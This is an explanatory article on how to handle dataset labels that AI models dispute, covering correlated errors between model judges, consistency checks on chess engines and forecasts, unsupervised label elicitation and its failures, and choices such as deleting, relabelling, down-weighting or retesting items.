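In the weak-to-strong experiments, researchers could score the student models against correct labels they had held back. Nobody has such labels for a question at the limit of human knowledge. The models that reject a label may be more accurate on that question than the person who wrote the label or anyone the engineer could ask to judge it.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, at first seemed to get several wrong. When the experts who had contributed those problems rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

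All five agents failed the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the problem's creator had information the agents lacked and that the solution plays on the terms of the question, so another auditor might call the question faulty. They kept the problem because researchers, too, sometimes have to work out the physics behind slightly imprecise data.

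Physicists found the same pattern on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which audited the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in three benchmarks drawn from public sources. Of 152 such failures, four were the model's mistakes and 148 came from the question, the key or the marking program. Many of the keys were correct, because on two of the benchmarks the most common fault was a marking program that rejected equivalent formulas.

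Models can also agree on a wrong answer when the key is correct. One competition problem asks how many ways there are to place black and white chips on a five-by-five grid so that each row and each column has only one colour and no further chip will fit. The correct answer, as in the key, is 902. In *Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (2026), four model reviewers all got it wrong at first, mostly by answering 1,024. That is the number of ways to assign a colour to each of the five rows and five columns, but some of those ways leave room for another chip. For example, if every row is assigned white and one column black, that column stays empty and could take a white chip.

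A consensus filter run at that point would have deleted a correct label. In a second round, two reviewers found the missing condition, and in a third, all four agreed on 902. The example illustrates the paper's method, so it doesn't show how often repeated review helps.

Experts can share a mistake too. According to AIhub's *An AI solution to an 80 year old problem has shocked mathematicians* (2026), mathematicians generally felt that a conjecture by Paul Erdős about patterns of dots was probably true, until OpenAI refuted it. A dataset built on expert opinion would have contained the wrong label for that conjecture.

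### How often two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett and colleagues studied the smallest possible consensus, in which two models judge the same claim. Suppose the first model accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second accepts a share p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is then

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

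The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated ones. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, the joint error is 4.0% + 5.8% = 9.8%. Replacing the second model with an equally accurate one whose correlation with the first is 0.26 lowers the joint error to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 26% of false claims, the joint error is 9.8% again.

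Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a verdict from a model's internal activations. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Choosing models from different families lowered the joint error only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the joint error rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

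Two of the five families contributed only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without them, mixing families still lowered the joint error by at most one percentage point. The joint error of individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an engineer learns much more by measuring it for a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

When both labeled the same share of claims as true, probes produced fewer joint errors than the models' own answers (9.1% compared with 13.3%). Nearly all of this reduction came from the probes' higher accuracy, because their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

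An engineer usually needs to know what share of the claims that both models accept are false. For a typical pair of models, that share ranged from 8% to 37% on three of the datasets, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. It was below 3% on a fourth dataset, made up of simple factual statements. The models gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, so these figures may not apply to models that reason first.

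### What a contradiction can prove

Calculating those percentages requires correct labels. Gorbett and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the joint error without labels, which they call the consistency floor. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. If both models accept both claims, the models must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. The consistency floor is the share of pairs on which this happens.

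Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim. An engineer without labels can count those six, which gives a floor of 6%, while the true rate is 10%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both do, the result is a shared flip, which the engineer can't distinguish from both models getting the pair right.

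As in the earlier example of two worlds with the same votes, more votes cannot reveal shared flips. The only upper limit the votes place on joint error is the rate at which both models accept the same claim. For typical pairs of models, this rate was between 71% and 94%, far above the real joint error of 2% to 33%.

On the three harder datasets, contradictions proved that at least 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false, while the actual share was 8% to 37%. The method finds fewer errors as models become more consistent. If a model never contradicts itself, the method can't prove any of its claims false, however many mistakes it shares with other models. Developers would most like to use such consistent models as judges.

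The same test can still help with a disputed label. An engineer can ask each model separately whether the recorded answer is right and whether the models' preferred answer is right. If both models accept both answers to a question that has only one correct answer, their vote against the label is poor evidence. The test would probably find no contradiction on the car-wash question, because a model that recommends walking would also reject driving. Someone also has to check that the two answers exclude each other, since a badly formed pair can make a model seem to contradict itself when it has made no error.

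Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to rank claims that the models had jointly accepted by how likely they were to be false. It reached an AUC of 0.82 on data like its training data but only about 0.65 on new datasets. Like the network in *Trust Functions*, it needs correct labels from a similar task.

### Consistency checks on superhuman chess engines

Consistency checks can expose errors even in systems that outperform every human. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). People often can't tell whether a rating is right, but they know that some positions must have equal ratings. For example, if there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board should not change the rating.

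| Change that shouldn't affect the rating | Positions tested | Rating moved by over 0.1 | Rating moved by over 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

In one position, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but its estimate fell to 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find bad cases found up to nine times more large failures than random sampling. Stockfish, the independent judge in the weak-to-strong chess experiments, also failed every type of check on some positions.

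Failing one of these checks proves that at least one of two ratings is wrong, but not which one. Passing proves little, as Fluri and colleagues note. They also tested GPT-4 on forecasts, where its probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. The sum was off by more than 20 points for 10.9% of questions. Asking the model to consider both versions together cut this to 2.9%, but large differences between its forecasts for paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trains a model to pass one check therefore can't assume that it is now consistent in general.

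### Training on labels that fit together

Consistency can also be used to create labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a dataset without any human answers. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

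Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets how much weight it gets. The penalty for contradictions keeps the method from simply calling everything true. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight.
2. Pick another item, give it the label the model finds most probable given the existing labels, and resolve any contradictions.
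3. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

Models trained on these labels were almost as accurate as models trained on correct ones, scoring 77.0% compared with 78.1% at judging solutions to school maths problems, and 90.9% compared with 92.0% on questions about common misconceptions. The most relevant test asked which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while a model trained on its own labels was right 79.7% of the time. Here, a filter that let the model overrule the annotators would usually have been right. The researchers could check this because the dataset recorded the gender each blogger had reported.

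Wen and colleagues also tested their method on a task they designed it to fail, in which the better of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because it can bring out only ideas that are already prominent in the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory in which the most coherent answers are those the pretrained model can describe most briefly. The right answer to a counterintuitive item is likely to fit badly with the model's existing predictions, so Wen and colleagues' method would tend to replace it with the models' usual mistake.

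Later tests were less encouraging. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues came close to the original results with much simpler methods, such as feeding a model's predictions back to it as examples. When they ran the published ICM code on preference data, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 items. Without correct labels to measure accuracy against, a user wouldn't have known when to stop.

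In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested one of these substitutes and several other methods. When the prompt described a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether public statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to compare against.

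Labels can also work well on average but fail for particular groups. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), ICM's labels worked as well as human labels for predicting the views of different groups. But they brought no significant improvement for Nigeria or Russia, and the results for Brazil got worse.

### Evidence that doesn't come from votes

Some labels can be checked in ways that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

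| Evidence | Labels it can rescue | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | Solutions to equations, counterexamples | Seconds of computing | The calculation may answer a different question |
| Machine-checked proof | Mathematical statements | Writing the question and the proof in a formal language | The formal question may not match the original |
| Executed code | Counts, simulations, the behaviour of programs | Computing time and a carefully written program | The program or its tests may be wrong |
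| Experiment | Facts about the physical world | Equipment, materials and skilled time | Measurement error |
| Later outcome | Forecasts, effects of decisions | Waiting | Some outcomes never become visible |

Calculation is the easiest check when it applies. The Jacobian conjecture is that if a map built from polynomials has the same non-zero value everywhere for a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, the map never sends two points to the same place. Fortune (2026) reported a counterexample whose determinant is −2 everywhere and which sends three different points to the same place. Mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture for decades, yet anyone with an algebra program can check the counterexample. If a dataset had labelled the conjecture "false" while every model and expert called it true, this calculation would have shown that the label was correct.

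Most mathematical results need a longer argument, and checking one by hand takes a lot of work. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), two or three referees examined each of 39 AI-written solutions to ten research problems. They often found that the solutions explained routine steps in detail and the hardest ones too briefly, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Referees also don't always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned these reviews into a test set. It excluded all solutions from one error-prone system and every solution on which the referees disagreed, which left 16 of the 39.

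A proof checker avoids these disagreements by verifying every step, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. It can confirm a correct label that every model rejects, if someone finds a proof. A person who understands both the original question and the formal statement still has to check that they mean the same thing, because the proof checker can't.

Running code works well for questions with a limited number of cases. A short program could check all 1,024 colourings in the chip puzzle, discard those that leave room for another chip, and count 902. But a program written by a model that had overlooked that condition would print 1,024 and appear to confirm the mistake. The person checking the label should therefore write the program's conditions from the question before seeing the models' reasoning.

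Experiments can settle physical questions that all the models and experts get wrong. They usually cost far more than running code, so a developer could justify them only for a few important labels or for a sample used to estimate a filter's precision.

Waiting for an outcome costs little money, but the answer may come too late to be useful. A single outcome is also weak evidence about a probability, because an event with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. Some outcomes can never be observed. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a suspect who stayed in jail, where nobody can observe whether the suspect would have committed another crime if released.

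None of these methods can settle preference labels, on which people may reasonably disagree. Recording how many people chose each response would at least prevent a filter from treating a minority view as a mistake.

### Delete, relabel, down-weight or retest

An engineer has to decide what to do with disputed items even when no outside evidence is available yet. In the earlier hypothetical dataset of 10,000 items, the models agreed on one alternative answer for 452 items, of which 380 were mislabelled and 72 were correctly labelled. The table compares five ways to treat these items. For the last one, it assumes that a stronger model matches half of the correct labels and 1% of the wrong ones, and that the engineer restores only the items whose labels the model matches.

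| Treatment | Wrong labels used in training | Correct labels used in training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep everything | 380 | 72 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 |
| Relabel with the models' answer | 72 | 380 |
| Give each item a quarter of its normal weight | 380, equivalent to 95 | 72, equivalent to 18 |
| Set aside and retest | 4 | 36 |

Relabelling leaves the most labels correct, and it is a good choice when a check has shown that nearly all the flagged labels are wrong. But the 72 new errors it introduces all repeat the models' mistakes, and they are hard to undo if the engineer has overwritten the original labels.

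Correcting a shared record can also take more than one check. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) analyses 16 stored copies of an answer that keep updating to match the majority. If 14 are wrong, checking and correcting copies at random takes 23 checks to give a 95% chance that the group eventually settles on the right answer. Checking each copy once takes 16 checks and guarantees that outcome, so a developer who corrects a label should correct every copy.

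Down-weighting reduces the damage from wrong labels, but it weakens correct ones by the same proportion. In the example, 84% of the remaining weight falls on wrong labels. Down-weighting makes sense when the engineer can't investigate further and losing a rare item completely would be harmful. In reinforcement learning, it has no effect on an item the model never solves, because that item produces no gradient at any weight.

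Deleting an item is simple and prevents a wrong label from doing harm. It is easiest to justify when similar items are plentiful. Repairing items keeps more of the data if experts are available. Ansari and colleagues' experts kept 49 of the 50 questions in a condensed matter physics benchmark, 29 of them after repairs. For the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they excluded flawed questions instead, which reduced the set from 202 to 116. The two benchmarks differ in quality, so the choice between repair and deletion explains only part of the gap.

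Setting items aside keeps them out of training for now without discarding them. Mistral applied the same idea when it used a second grader to recheck problems that a weaker model had failed. A black hole problem in *TheoPhysEval* shows why this can work. Two weaker agents with web access used formulas for five dimensions when the problem had four. Without web access, three weaker agents calculated lengths where they needed areas. Astra solved the problem with web access, so a retest with Astra would have restored a label that the weaker agents rejected.

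The price of a retest varies widely. Astra cost an average of $2.33 per physics problem. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a more elaborate system cost about $350 per research problem in mathematics and solved six of nine, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 and solved four. Each additional problem solved therefore cost roughly $1,500. It makes sense to try a cheap query on every item first and save the expensive system for those that would matter most if their labels were right.

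The stronger model should answer without seeing the label or the earlier votes. If its answer matches the label on a question with many possible answers, that is good evidence for keeping the item. If its answer also differs from the label, that is weaker evidence against the label, because the model may share the others' misconception. The equation problem that all five agents failed would stay set aside until a model solved it or someone checked the creator's equation against the curve.
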